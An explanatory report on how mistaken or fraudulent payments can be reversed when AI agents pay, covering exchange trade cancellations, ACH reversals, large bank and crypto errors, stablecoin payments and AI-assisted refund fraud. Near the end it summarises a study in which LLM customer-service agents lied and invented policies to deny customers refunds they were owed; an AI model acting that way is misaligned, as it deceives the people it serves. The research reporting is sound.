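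There was also a good argument for leaving the loss with Knight, a professional firm that had failed to control its own software. Cancelling its trades would have moved part of the cost to people who had done nothing wrong. But a correction system that leaves the loss with whoever made the error doesn't protect those who can't bear it. Knight remained a separate company for less than a year before its parent merged, in July 2013, with GETCO, another of the firms that had written to the SEC in 2010.

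### From cancelling trades to preventing them

In 2013 exchanges began using price bands, under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. Software calculates a reference price from recent trades and blocks any trade more than a set percentage above or below it. For most large companies' shares the band is 5% for most of the day, so a share with a reference price of $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

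A price band still allows a large fall if it is real, because the reference price follows the market down. It also removes most of the uncertainty that kept buyers away in 2010, since a firm that buys inside the band can be fairly sure its trade will not be cancelled.

For years, however, the exchanges kept their old cancellation rules as well, so a trade could take place within the band and still be void. In September 2022 the SEC let one exchange, Cboe BZX, end most of this overlap, and others followed. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022) sets out the version that Nasdaq BX adopted. A trade inside the bands during normal hours now stands, with a few exceptions:

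- The bands did not cover the trade, as with certain securities and the opening auction.
- A technical fault let the trade happen outside the bands or after a halt.
- The reference price was itself wrong, in certain cases such as a newly listed share or one whose company had just been restructured.

Trades before the market opens or after it closes remain open to review, because the bands do not operate then.

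The last exception shows how a safeguard can rely on the same error it is meant to catch. In the notice's example, a company replaces every ten of its shares with one, so a share that closed at $5 should open at $50, but it opens at $5 by mistake. The software sets the bands around that price, at $4.50 and $5.50, so every trade between them passes the check even though $5 is 90% too low. The exchange can then cancel trades by comparing them with $50. An agent's spending limit could fail in the same way if it relied on the same wrong exchange rate as the agent.

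Price bands don't prevent errors in the number or size of orders. The SEC relies on a different rule for those, adopted in November 2010, which requires brokers to block duplicate orders and orders above preset limits before they reach an exchange. That rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it.

### When the safeguards failed

Exchanges still cancel trades in bulk when prevention fails. On 24 January 2023, staff at the New York Stock Exchange made an error involving a backup system, and the exchange skipped the opening auction for many stocks. That auction normally sets the first reference price for the price bands. Some prices swung wildly, and the exchange cancelled trades in about 250 securities.

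On 3 June 2024 the bands themselves were faulty, after a problem with the system that publishes them. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which cost more than $600,000 each, sold for $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled these trades the same day. But while trading was paused, some customers of Interactive Brokers had placed orders to buy at whatever price was available, probably hoping to pay about $185. When trading resumed, their orders went through at up to about $742,000 a share. The exchange refused to cancel those purchases, and Interactive Brokers said it lost about $48 million after taking over many of them.

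People who had sold far too cheaply got their shares back, but buyers who had overpaid by less than 25% did not get their money back, even though the same fault caused both losses. The buyers had also been trying to profit from an obvious mistake, so they had a weaker claim to sympathy. Still, their broker's loss shows that people's reactions to one round of errors can cause a second, which the rules may not cover.

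### How far exchanges resemble card payments

Exchanges can settle thousands of cases in an evening because their test is simple. In 2010 they compared each trade's price with the price at 2.40 p.m., and they already had both numbers. They did not need to know what the seller had wanted. The hypothetical claims office in the previous section needs about 110 staff because people have to read each claim. A price check would not help much there, because a mistaken purchase, such as the ski jacket bought for Lisbon, may well have been correctly priced.

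Even the exchanges did not fully know what had happened. Berman said a dedicated team took three months to combine the exchanges' order records into one database because each exchange used its own format. The exchanges could cancel trades without knowing why prices had collapsed, but a bank deciding who should pay for an agent's error often needs to know the cause.

Timing also helped the exchanges. In 2010 money and shares changed hands three business days after a trade, so if an exchange cancelled a trade the same evening, neither side had anything to send back. By contrast, when a shopper notices an agent's mistake, the shop has often already shipped the goods.

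Exchanges also deal directly with brokers, which know the rules and, unlike most shops, must hold capital against losses. Twelve exchanges could adopt almost the same rule on the same day, but a single purchase by an agent can fall under several sets of rules.

Consumer payments should be easier to correct than stock trades in one respect. The exchanges let bad trades stand largely to protect traders who had relied on them, sometimes by reselling the shares within seconds. Most shoppers don't resell what they buy, so refunding one doesn't affect the others' purchases. If a fault makes an agent order a duplicate kettle for each of 50,000 customers, there is little reason to treat any of them worse because the others had the same problem, provided that the shops can afford the refunds.

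Since 2014, exchanges have also been able to treat a series of trades in one security as a single event, even on different days, if all of them relied on the same badly wrong information about the shares. This lets exchanges avoid repeating the same investigation. Card rules treat each dispute separately and have no obvious equivalent.

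## Can money sent by mistake be recovered once it has moved?

Money sent by mistake is easiest to recover when the sender controls the accounts that received it and acts before the recipients move it. Otherwise the sender needs the recipients' consent or a court order, and a court will consider whether the recipients had a right to keep the money. Under good conditions, one very large error can be easier to reverse than thousands of small ones. Some agents now make payments in stablecoins, which normally only the recipient can send back.

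### Why one large error can be easier to reverse

Suppose a company's payroll agent pays 20,000 employees $2,000 each, then sends the same payments again twenty minutes later. The company will probably notice quickly, because an extra $40 million has left its account. It has one log that shows both batches, knows who received what, and admits that the fault was its own. Once it establishes that the second batch was a duplicate, it knows that all 20,000 payments in that batch were mistakes, without having to ask each employee what they wanted.

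If a faulty update made a shopping agent buy the wrong jacket for 20,000 customers, those mistakes would also share a cause, but the money would have gone to many shops that sent goods in return. Each purchase would look normal until the customer explained what she had asked for. A shared cause makes errors easier to reverse only if someone can identify them from the records.

### Reversing a file of payments in the US

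US companies pay most wages, and many suppliers, through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network in which banks exchange files that can each hold thousands of payments. A company that has sent a faulty file can send a reversing file to pull the payments back. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021), from the organisation that writes the network's rules, permits this for four kinds of error:

- The payment was a duplicate.
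- It went to a different account from the one intended.
- The amount was wrong.
- The date was wrong, because the company took money too early or paid it too late.

The company has five banking days to reverse the payments, counted from the settlement date, when the banks settle the payments between themselves. Unless the faulty file was a duplicate, the company must send a correcting file along with the reversing file, according to Nacha's *ACH Risk Management 2023* (2023). If the payroll agent had paid everyone $20,000 instead of $2,000, the company would have to take back $20,000 from each employee and pay $2,000 again, because a reversal must be for the full amount. Stockman Bank's *Reversals*, a guide for the bank's customers, adds that the company must act within 24 hours of discovering the error. The employees must receive notice, but they don't have to agree.

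Even so, a reversal can fail. Increase's *ACH Reversals*, a guide from a payments company, explains that a reversal is an ordinary transfer in the other direction, so the employee's bank can return it. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) confirms that the receiving bank doesn't have to process a reversal and may return it if the account holds too little money. If the employee has already spent the second $2,000 on rent, the company may therefore be unable to recover it for the time being. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) advises that the company may try again, but only within the same five banking days.

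If 5% of the employees had emptied their accounts, the company would recover $38 million almost at once through the reversing file. It would then have to pursue 1,000 people for the other $2 million, which is the kind of case-by-case work that overwhelms claims offices.

The permitted reasons for a reversal also leave out some mistakes that agents are likely to make. If an agent pays an invoice for goods nobody ordered, the amount, account and date may all match the invoice, in which case the company seems to have no ground for a reversal. In 2023 Nacha proposed, among other changes, letting companies reverse files they had sent because of fraud. That would help if an attacker had hijacked the agent, but not if the agent had simply misjudged the invoice.

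### Santander's Christmas payments

On Christmas Day 2021, the UK arm of the bank Santander made much the same mistake as the payroll agent when it duplicated about 75,000 payments from 2,000 of its business customers. The duplicates were worth £130 million in total, or about £1,700 each. The extra money came from Santander's own reserves, so its customers lost nothing (Harty, 2021, *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*).

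The recipients included the businesses' employees and suppliers, some of whom had accounts at other banks. Santander could not withdraw the money from those accounts itself and had to ask those banks to retrieve it, according to LBC's *Santander pays £130m to tens of thousands of people and businesses* (2021).

Even so, Santander had "largely" recovered the money by 2 February 2022, less than six weeks after the error, according to *Santander profits soar but fraud remains a problem* (Neville, 2022). The bank doesn't appear to have published the exact share it recovered or explained what happened to the rest.

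Some recipients had probably spent the money. English law generally requires people to repay money they received by mistake, but someone who spent it in good faith may have a defence. For example, an employee who received a second salary on Christmas Day could have taken it for a bonus. That defence is much harder to use after the bank has told the recipient about the error, so a quick warning helps the sender even if the money comes back slowly.

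### Citibank and the Revlon lenders

Citibank had fewer recipients to deal with, but some refused to return the money. It handled the payments on a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the whole loan as repaid and divert the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account.

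The diversion required staff to fill in three fields, but they filled in only one. Three people had to approve the payment, and all three wrongly believed that one field was enough, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In Re* (2022). Their approvals gave little protection because they shared this misunderstanding. Several agents running on one model may likewise miss the same error.

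Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders returned roughly $385 million, or about 43%, according to Fox Business' *Judge lets Revlon lenders keep Citi's botched $500M payment*. Ten investment firms kept about $500 million. They had a good reason to keep it, because before the mistake they could have sold $500 million of this debt for only $100 million to $150 million. Investors understood Revlon to be deeply insolvent, and its loans were trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

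The firms relied on a rule of New York law called discharge for value. Under this rule, a creditor who receives money it is owed can sometimes keep it, even if the payer sent it by mistake, as long as the creditor didn't know about the mistake. In February 2021 a trial judge agreed with the firms. He had frozen the money while he considered the case, but refused to keep it frozen during the appeal. Citibank feared that without the freeze it would struggle to get the money back even if it won, according to ABI's *Judge Says Revlon Lenders Can Access Citi's Mistaken Loan Payment*.

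In September 2022 the appeals court overturned the ruling for two reasons. It held that the lenders had no right to the principal yet, because the loan wasn't due for another three years when the payment was made. It also held that the firms had enough warning signs to put them on notice of a mistake. *I Can't Get No Satisfaction*, a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, lists some of these signs. Revlon could have bought back its debt for far less than the full price. It had also just offered investors an exchange of other notes to stop the loan from falling due early, a step that would have been pointless if it was about to repay the loan.

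By mid-December 2022, 28 months after the error, about three quarters of the mistaken payments had been returned, according to a letter from both sides' lawyers quoted by Insurance Journal (2022). Bloomberg's *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory* reported that all ten firms had by then agreed to return their share of the $504 million that creditors still held when Citibank won its appeal.

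The Citibank case partly supports the hopeful view of large errors, because one lawsuit resolved the matter for all ten firms. But two years in court made sense for Citibank because $500 million was at stake, and would not make sense for someone trying to recover the price of a $400 jacket.

The appeals court's reasoning could also matter when agents pay bills. Suppose a property manager's agent pays a plumber's overdue $900 invoice with money the manager had set aside for taxes. Under New York law, the plumber could probably keep the money because he was owed it and had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent pays the same invoice twice, the plumber would normally have to return the second $900 because he was not owed it. The sender may therefore recover one mistaken payment and not another, even though the two look identical in the agent's log.

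### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoins

Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made by far the largest of these errors and recovered nearly all of the money on the same day. On the evening of 6 February 2026, it meant to give 249 winners of a promotion a total of about 620,000 won, or roughly $400, but an employee entered the prizes in bitcoin instead of won. The winners received about 620,000 bitcoin. At about 100 million won per coin, these were worth some 62 trillion won, or roughly $40 billion.

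Bithumb held about 42,000 bitcoins, and the other 578,000 it credited to the winners existed only as entries in its own records, according to figures in Digital Today's *Bithumb mispayment incident spreads, Lee Chan-jin calls it disastrous*. The winners' accounts were on its system, so Bithumb could freeze them and delete the credits without asking a bank or a court. It blocked trading and withdrawals after about 35 minutes.

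That was long enough for 86 people to sell 1,788 coins. According to Financial News' *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin* (2026), Bithumb recovered most of the proceeds within hours, as won or other cryptocurrencies. By 4.30 the next morning it was still missing the equivalent of 125 coins, worth about 13 billion won. Users had moved about 3 billion won of this to their bank accounts and had apparently spent the other 10 billion on other cryptocurrencies.

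Bithumb then contacted people one by one. In March it sued four users who had not repaid, for a total of about 644 million won (a little over $400,000). According to *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* (박, 2026), Bithumb has won three of the cases, and those judgments are final. The court is due to rule on the largest claim, for 430 million won, on 19 January 2027. Kim (2026) reported in *Of 62 Trillion Won, 700 Million Is Still Unrecovered* that some users refused to repay, arguing that the mistake was the company's fault. The argument is weak because Bithumb had advertised prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won, and nobody could have thought 2,000 bitcoins was the intended prize.

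Recovering the coins did not undo all the damage. The sudden sales pushed down the price of bitcoin on Bithumb, which hurt other customers who were selling at the time. Bithumb paid about 2.5 billion won in compensation, according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026). That is almost four times what it sued the four users for. Bithumb also replaced the 1,788 coins from its own holdings, so that its reserves again matched what it owed customers.

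Despite the quick recovery, South Korea's financial regulator ordered inspections of every exchange's controls, and pending legislation would make exchanges strictly liable for users' losses from data-processing errors, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026).

### What separates the three cases

| | Santander | Citibank | Bithumb |
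|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by mistake | £130 million in 75,000 payments | About $894 million | 620,000 bitcoins, worth about 62 trillion won |
| Where the money went | Accounts at many banks, including rivals | Accounts that Citibank did not control | Accounts on Bithumb's own system |
| Recovered without a court | Most of it, in under six weeks | About 43% | 99.7% on the same day, and most of the rest later |
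| Main obstacle to the rest | Other banks had to retrieve it | Lenders claimed a right to keep it | Users had sold coins before the freeze |
| Time to the end of the dispute | Unclear | 28 months | At least 11 months |

Bithumb sent about 45 times as much as Citibank in dollars but recovered it far faster because it controlled the accounts, so the size of the error explains very little here. Quoine, the exchange in the Singapore case, also controlled its records and restored every balance within a day, but a court later held that it had no right to do so. Bithumb was in a stronger legal position because its users had given nothing in exchange for the coins.

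A third of the Bithumb winners sold coins before the freeze. They had to notice the money, decide what to do and place an order, which an agent watching an account could do in seconds. If agents managed the recipients' money too, even a 35-minute response might be too slow. This is a guess based on how agents work, since none of the three errors involved them.

An AI company whose agents make a mistake will usually be in Santander's position or a worse one. It has the log and knows what caused the mistake, but the money is in the accounts of shops and strangers.

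### Instant payments in Britain and Brazil

Most bank transfers in the UK arrive within seconds, and the sender can't reverse them. Fraudsters exploit this by persuading people to send money themselves, for example by posing as a bank or a builder. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five business days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. In the first nine months, victims got back 88% of the money they lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which designed the scheme.

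Brazil took a different approach with Pix, its central bank's instant payment system. Since November 2021, fraud victims have been able to ask their bank to start a special return procedure. The bank that received the money freezes whatever is left in the account and, if the banks agree there was fraud, sends it back. In its early years the procedure recovered less than a tenth of what victims claimed, largely because fraudsters emptied the accounts within minutes. Since February 2026, banks have also had to trace the money through later accounts, so victims may now recover a larger share.

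British victims get paid whether or not anyone recovers the money from the fraudster, while Brazilian victims depend on what the banks can still find. The gap between 88% and less than 10% therefore does not mean that British banks are nine times better at recovering stolen money. Banks can promise compensation even for a payment that nobody can reverse, as long as a rule makes them bear the cost.

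However, neither scheme is meant for honest mistakes. Suppose a woman in Leeds asks her agent to pay a builder £4,800, but the agent gets one digit of the account number wrong and pays a stranger. Nobody deceived her, so the reimbursement rule does not apply. Her bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but if the stranger refuses to return it, she may have to sue. If the agent pays the right builder for the wrong job, she has an ordinary dispute with the builder.

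Pix's return procedure covers fraud and failures in the banks' own systems. A customer can use it if a bank's software sends a payment twice, but a customer who enters the wrong details has to rely on the recipient's goodwill or the courts. A mistake by a customer's own AI agent probably counts as the customer's mistake. If the bank supplied the agent, the customer could argue that the bank's system had failed, but that would stretch a rule written for faults in processing payments.

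A hijacked agent is a harder case under the British scheme, because the scheme protects consumers whom a fraudster has deceived, and here the fraudster has manipulated the software. The customer could argue instead that she never authorised the payment, which would fall under separate refund rules. Her bank might answer that she authorised the agent, as an American bank might under Regulation E.

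### How agents pay with stablecoins

Some agents don't use banks or cards at all. They pay with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar. The best-known method is x402, a protocol that reports hundreds of millions of payments. Its name comes from a code that web servers can send to say that a page requires payment. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, explain how it works. If an agent wants a weather forecast that costs two cents, the steps are:

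1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the ways to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for the payment and repeats its request.
4. A service called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared record of who owns which tokens.
5. The server sends the forecast.

In the simplest version of this payment system, called "exact", the agent authorises the advertised price, and nobody can reverse the payment once it has gone through. In a second version, the agent authorises a maximum, and the seller charges for what the agent uses. In a third, the agent deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller cashes in many vouchers together. None of the three automatically refunds the buyer if the seller fails to deliver. To give a refund, the seller has to make a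 new payment.

Finality suits the purchases that x402 was built for. An agent that buys a two-cent forecast receives it moments after paying, so a long dispute period would have little use. Disputes would also cost too much, since card issuers spend about $10 to process each one. Finality lets a seller sell to software it knows nothing about, because the buyer can't take the money back three months later.

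The design works less well for larger purchases. Mohammadkhani and colleagues point out that people often cancel flights, hotel rooms and plumbers' appointments, and that the seller should not own the money before delivering. They have a commercial interest in the problem because their employer, XDC AI, is developing a way to hold such payments in escrow. But the gap they describe follows from the protocol's own steps.

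Suppose a seller's server misplaces a decimal point and charges $2.00 for the two-cent forecast. A million agents buy it once each before anyone notices, and together they overpay by $1.98 million. This error has everything that made the payroll mistake easy to reverse, including a single cause, a single recipient and payments that anyone can read on the blockchain. But no bank handles the payments, and no operator can delete the entries as Bithumb did. Companies that issue the major stablecoins can freeze tokens at an address, but they mostly do so for the police or the courts, not for customers who paid too much.

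An honest seller could still make a million refund payments at its own expense. If a dishonest seller kept the money, each buyer would have to decide whether to sue over $1.98, possibly without knowing the seller's name or country.

If the fault were in the agents, the buyers would be even worse off. An agent stuck in a loop might buy the same forecast 50,000 times, for $1,000 in total. The seller would have charged the right price and delivered every time, so even an honest seller could reasonably refuse a refund. The buyer can limit the damage only in advance, for example by keeping no more than $20 in the agent's wallet.

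## Can agents be used to claim refunds that are not owed?

Agents could make false refund claims very easy to file, but nobody appears to have documented an agent filing one by itself. The evidence so far concerns people who use AI tools to fake damage, such as a cracked shoe or mouldy fruit. Shops and platforms have never been very good at spotting such lies. They could trust customers partly because lying took time, and agents save most of that time.

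### Why effort has protected refund systems

A false claim makes money on average when:

q · V > c + expected penalty

V is the value of the refund, q is the chance that the shop approves it, and c is the cost of making the claim, including the value of the claimant's time. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss, such as the loss of an account.

As an invented example, suppose a man considers falsely claiming that a $20 lamp arrived broken. The shop approves 60% of such claims, so the claim is worth $12 on average, and the expected penalty is $5. If the claim takes him half an hour and he values his time at $15 an hour, he spends $7.50 worth of time and loses $0.50 on average. If an agent does the work for $0.05, he gains $6.95 on average.

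The difference matters most to someone who wants to make many false claims. Making a thousand by hand would take 500 hours and lose $500, while making them with the agent would bring in $6,950 for almost no work.

To make the agent's claims unprofitable, the shop would have to cut its approval rate from 60% to about 25%, or raise the expected penalty to almost $12. A lower approval rate would also hurt honest customers, unless the shop can tell their claims from false ones. Raising the expected penalty is more promising because a thousand similar claims leave a pattern, but the shop has to notice that they came from one person.

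The formula doesn't account for people's reluctance to lie. Most people would not lie for $6.95, and making claims easier to file won't change that. But the few who would lie can each use agents to do it far more often.

In card disputes, q may be well above 0.6. Cardholders win about nine in ten disputes, according to Escalent, though that average includes honest claims. A fifth of the card issuers it surveyed did not track how many transactions each customer disputed, which makes repeat offenders harder to catch. Two thirds of those issuers said they didn't want to inconvenience customers.

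### What sellers in China describe

The most detailed account of AI-assisted refund fraud comes from China, where many online shopping platforms have a "refund only" policy that lets buyers get their money back and keep the goods. This saves the cost of shipping back cheap or perishable items, but a photograph is often the only evidence of a defect. Most buyers pay the platform directly from a bank account or mobile wallet, so the platform settles disputes instead of a card issuer. Merchants bear the losses and cannot opt out.

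Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 17 merchants and 13 platform workers about these disputes. One person had done both jobs, so there were 29 people in all. They described fraud at four stages of a transaction:

| Stage | What dishonest buyers do | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | Exploit discounts and shipping subsidies through many accounts | Invented histories that make the accounts look like real people's |
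| Dispute | Claim a defect that doesn't exist | Realistic pictures of the defect, and forged messages in which the seller agrees to a refund |
| Return | Get the refund before the seller has inspected the goods, then send back something else | Pictures that mislead the platform's automated checks |
| Negotiation | Threaten bad reviews or complaints to regulators unless the seller pays | Fake pictures to publish with the threat |

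AI seems to have changed the dispute stage most. Interviewees described faked pictures of mould on durians, cracks along the edge of a shoe and a phone case snapped in two. One merchant found that a buyer had used the same altered picture to seek compensation from four shops. Merchants recalled that before AI, some buyers ripped clothes or broke mirrors to fake a defect. With a faked picture, a buyer can get a refund and still have an undamaged product.

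Merchants start by checking whether the damage is physically plausible. A toy seller doubted that a plastic phone case would snap so neatly across the middle. A clothing seller rejected a claim that a zip had fallen off a new garment, because the zip was fully embedded in it. Others ask for a video or photographs from several angles, which are harder to fake consistently. Some offer an exchange because they think a fraudster only wants cash. Merchants also consult colleagues, compare cases with other merchants and run pictures through AI detectors, while platforms look at the buyer's record.

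These defences fall short for several reasons. The fakes keep improving, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people were only about 61% accurate at judging whether images were AI-generated. Buyers mostly refuse to provide videos, and merchants can't force them to. Ten of the 29 people thought privacy rules were an obstacle to sharing a fraud database between platforms.

Even a merchant who could prove the fraud may not find it worthwhile to do so. A fruit seller said that the profit on one order was about one yuan (roughly $0.14), far less than the labour of reporting a buyer was worth. Twelve of the 17 merchants complained that producing evidence was a far greater burden for them than making a claim was for the buyer. Eleven described trying to protect their ratings, often by paying doubtful claims because a bad review would cost more.

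Platforms also have reasons to pay. One platform worker said that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) were basically approved on the spot, and that nobody got a reward for stopping fraud. Another said that staff who answered too few messages lost their bonus. Once the platform has paid a refund and closed the case, a merchant who finds a problem with the returned goods can rarely get the money back.

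In the formula, q is high, and c and the expected penalty are both close to zero. One merchant said that buyers whose claims are refused still keep the item, so trying costs them nothing.

A small interview study cannot show how common the fraud is. Zhang and colleagues spoke to sellers and platform staff but not to buyers or fraudsters, and relied on what people remembered. Merchants will have missed the most convincing fakes. They may also have suspected honest buyers, since they often had no way to prove that a picture was fake. For example, one merchant was suspicious when buyers said they had already thrown the item away, but an honest buyer would probably throw away a mouldy durian too.

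There is thinner evidence of the same fraud elsewhere. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database reports fake pictures of damaged goods on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac (*AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms*, 2026). Practical Ecommerce reports that two US retailers, Bogg Bag and Boll & Branch, have also received falsified evidence.

Dataconomy's *Retailers struggle to spot AI doctored images in refund requests* (2025) quotes the head of Forter, which sells fraud detection, as saying that refund claims with AI-doctored images rose by more than 15% worldwide in 2025. We can't tell how many more claims that is without knowing how many there were before. The article also describes a Chinese buyer whom police detained over a fabricated video of crabs. The seller had noticed that the crabs had the wrong number of legs and changed sex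 between clips. Sellers probably can't rely on such obvious mistakes for long.

### Disputes over goods that did arrive

A customer can also keep the goods and dispute the card payment. The industry calls this "friendly fraud" or "first-party misuse". Americans disputed 158 million card transactions in 2025, 29% more than in 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek figures cited in *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"* (Toohey, 2026). Nobody knows how many of those customers were lying.

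Published estimates of first-party misuse, also called friendly fraud, run from 17% to 86%, partly because they measure different things. The lowest is from Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for merchants. They attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to first-party misuse. Merchants surveyed by Chargebacks911, which sells help with disputes, attributed 43.8% of all chargebacks to friendly fraud. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) reports that the share is 86% among chargebacks the company handles, based on the company's own data. Publicity for Chargebacks911 in FF News attributes another figure, 75%, to Visa.

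Merchants lose money on these disputes and Chargebacks911 earns money from them, so both have reasons to see a lot of fraud. Fraud is also loosely defined. Visa's definition covers false disputes "whether intentional or unintentional", so it can include a dispute from a customer who forgot about a subscription. Chargebacks911 concedes that many claims are hard to classify.

It isn't clear that first-party misuse is growing. In Visa's survey, 64% of merchants said it had increased over the past year, but the share of fraudulent disputes they attributed to it fell from 20% to 17%. The survey included more European merchants than before, which may explain part of the fall. Among members of the Merchant Risk Council, the trade body that helped run the survey, only 38% reported an increase. Of the merchants who saw an increase, 30% blamed newer fraud tools and tactics, including AI that customers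 use to misrepresent what they received.

An analyst at Juniper Research told Bloomberg that outright theft explains only a small part of the rise in disputes. He attributed more of it to confusing merchant names, forgotten subscriptions and customers' growing willingness to dispute charges they know are real. Toohey adds that return policies have become stricter and customer service harder to reach, which leaves some people with no remedy except a dispute.

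Friendly fraud can be hard to tell from a genuine complaint, as one of Toohey's examples shows. A customer received a damaged sofa, then a mismatched replacement, and spent a year trying to resolve the problem before disputing the charge and offering to give the sofa back. The merchant never collected it, and the customer kept both the sofa and the money. Toohey calls this real friendly fraud, but the complaint was genuine and the customer had offered to return the sofa.

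### "My agent bought it"

Agents give customers a new reason to dispute a purchase. Jonathan Razi, whose company Findustry AI sells dispute software to merchants, expects more customers to say "I didn't do that" or "I didn't mean that" about orders they had authorised an agent to place (Dautner, 2026, *Payments entrepreneur strikes again*). Razi has a commercial interest in this prediction, but the concern is reasonable. A customer who regrets buying a $300 coat can say that her agent misunderstood her. The merchant sees the same order whether or not she is lying, and the agent's provider holds the record of her instruction that would settle the question.

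The excuse will often be true. It is more believable when the agent buys without asking, because a customer who approved the coat with her fingerprint can't easily claim she never saw it. On 25 November, Shopify began giving merchants more evidence to dispute chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). This evidence can show that the customer authorised the agent, but it may not show whether the agent did what she wanted.

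In a survey in the *Q4 2025 Digital Trust Index* (2025) from Sift, another seller of fraud prevention, 61% of consumers said they would blame the AI company if an agent's order went wrong, and 39% would blame the merchant. A chargeback takes the money from the merchant whichever one the customer blames. Sift expects disputes to rise temporarily and then perhaps fall as better records of authorisation make false claims harder.

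### Automated claims and automated rebuttals

Merchants are also automating their side of disputes. Findustry's agent collects evidence from a merchant's systems, interprets the card network's requirements, and writes and submits the rebuttal, according to a press release covered in PYMNTS's *Maverick Payments Integrates Findustry AI Agent to Automate Chargeback Rebuttals* (2026). Shopify also gathers and sends evidence automatically, and its AI assistant advises merchants on how to respond. Escalent reports that many card issuers are adopting AI tools to help them decide disputes. OpenAI's Dots can already start refund requests, so software could soon handle a dispute from the claim through the merchant's response to the decision.

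Cheap rebuttals would make more disputes worth fighting. Merchants in Visa's survey put the average cost of resolving a first-party misuse dispute at $82. At that cost, a merchant would lose $62 by fighting a $20 dispute, even if certain to win. If a rebuttal cost $1, the same dispute would be worth fighting even with a 10% chance of success.

This would make false claims less profitable. In the lamp example, if automated rebuttals cut the approval rate from 60% to 30%, the agent's average gain would fall from $6.95 to $0.95. At 25%, the agent would lose $0.05 on average.

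But rebuttals only help separate true claims from false ones if the merchant has relevant evidence. A delivery record is useful against someone who falsely says a parcel never came, the most common kind of refund abuse in Visa's survey. It doesn't show whether the contents were broken, and it counts against an honest customer whose parcel was stolen from her doorstep. And if people still make the final decision, more claims and rebuttals will lengthen their queue.

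In all the frauds in this section, people chose to lie and used AI to help. Dataconomy mentions reports that organised crime groups automate false claims, but people run those groups. There seems to be no recorded case of an agent deciding by itself to claim money that its principal was not owed.

The closest evidence comes from agents that act for companies rather than customers. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether 18 models, acting as customer service agents, would lie to avoid paying customers what they were owed. The researchers wrote 112 cases in eight areas, including retail refunds, airline refunds and rental deposits. The customer was entitled to what they asked for in 64 of the cases, and the company was right to refuse in the other 48.

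Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed. They then gave it a private business goal, such as keeping the money in the company, without telling it to lie. A simulated customer argued its case and could look up the policy. The researchers counted lies only if the model had answered the neutral question correctly, so that they would not mistake ignorance for dishonesty.

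Some models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others did so in several of the eight areas. When the researchers explicitly told the models to deny what was owed, most lied substantially more. In five of the areas, the most common lie was an invented policy, such as a rule about opened packages. Training the models to be honest reduced the lying.

These simulations tested only agents that worked for companies. An agent told to get a customer's money back has a similar incentive in the other direction, so it might exaggerate a defect without being asked to, though this is only a guess. If it did, the customer might not know that the claim was false.

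### What tighter rules cost honest claimants

Retailers and their delivery partners have begun to respond to AI-generated damage claims, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Damage Claims Trigger Retail Crackdown on Return Fraud*. Shops that expect false claims can ask for more proof, make buyers return the goods or refuse more claims, but all of these affect honest customers too. Dataconomy warns that stricter return policies could inconvenience them.

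Extra paperwork may be the worst of these options. Suppose a shop adds a form that takes a person 20 minutes and an agent a few seconds. At $15 an hour, the form costs an honest customer who fills it in herself $5 of her time, while it costs a claimant with an agent less than a cent. Paperwork used to discourage false claims because everyone had to do it themselves, but once some claimants can automate it, it mainly discourages those who don't.

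Making buyers return the goods works better, because an agent can't post them. A buyer who falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken gains nothing if they have to send it back. But an honest buyer then has to pack up broken glass and perhaps pay for postage. Returning mouldy fruit or a $4 phone case costs more than the item is worth, so platforms stopped asking for it.

Software that flags suspicious claims also flags some honest ones, and even a low error rate can produce many false alarms because most claims are probably honest. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are false. A detector that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will flag 400 false claims and 475 honest ones. If the shop refused every flagged claim, more than half of the claims it refused would be honest.

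Merchants already mistake some legitimate orders for fraud. In Visa's survey, about two thirds of merchants estimated that they had wrongly treated between 2% and 10% of their online orders as fraud, and the report suggests the problem may be getting worse.

The effort of claiming a refund deters honest claims as well as false ones. Suppose a hotel overcharges a guest by $6 and refunds 90% of guests who complain. Complaining would get her $5.40 back on average, but if it takes half an hour that she values at $7.50, she is better off not complaining. If an agent can complain for her at a cost of $0.05, she gains $5.35 on average.

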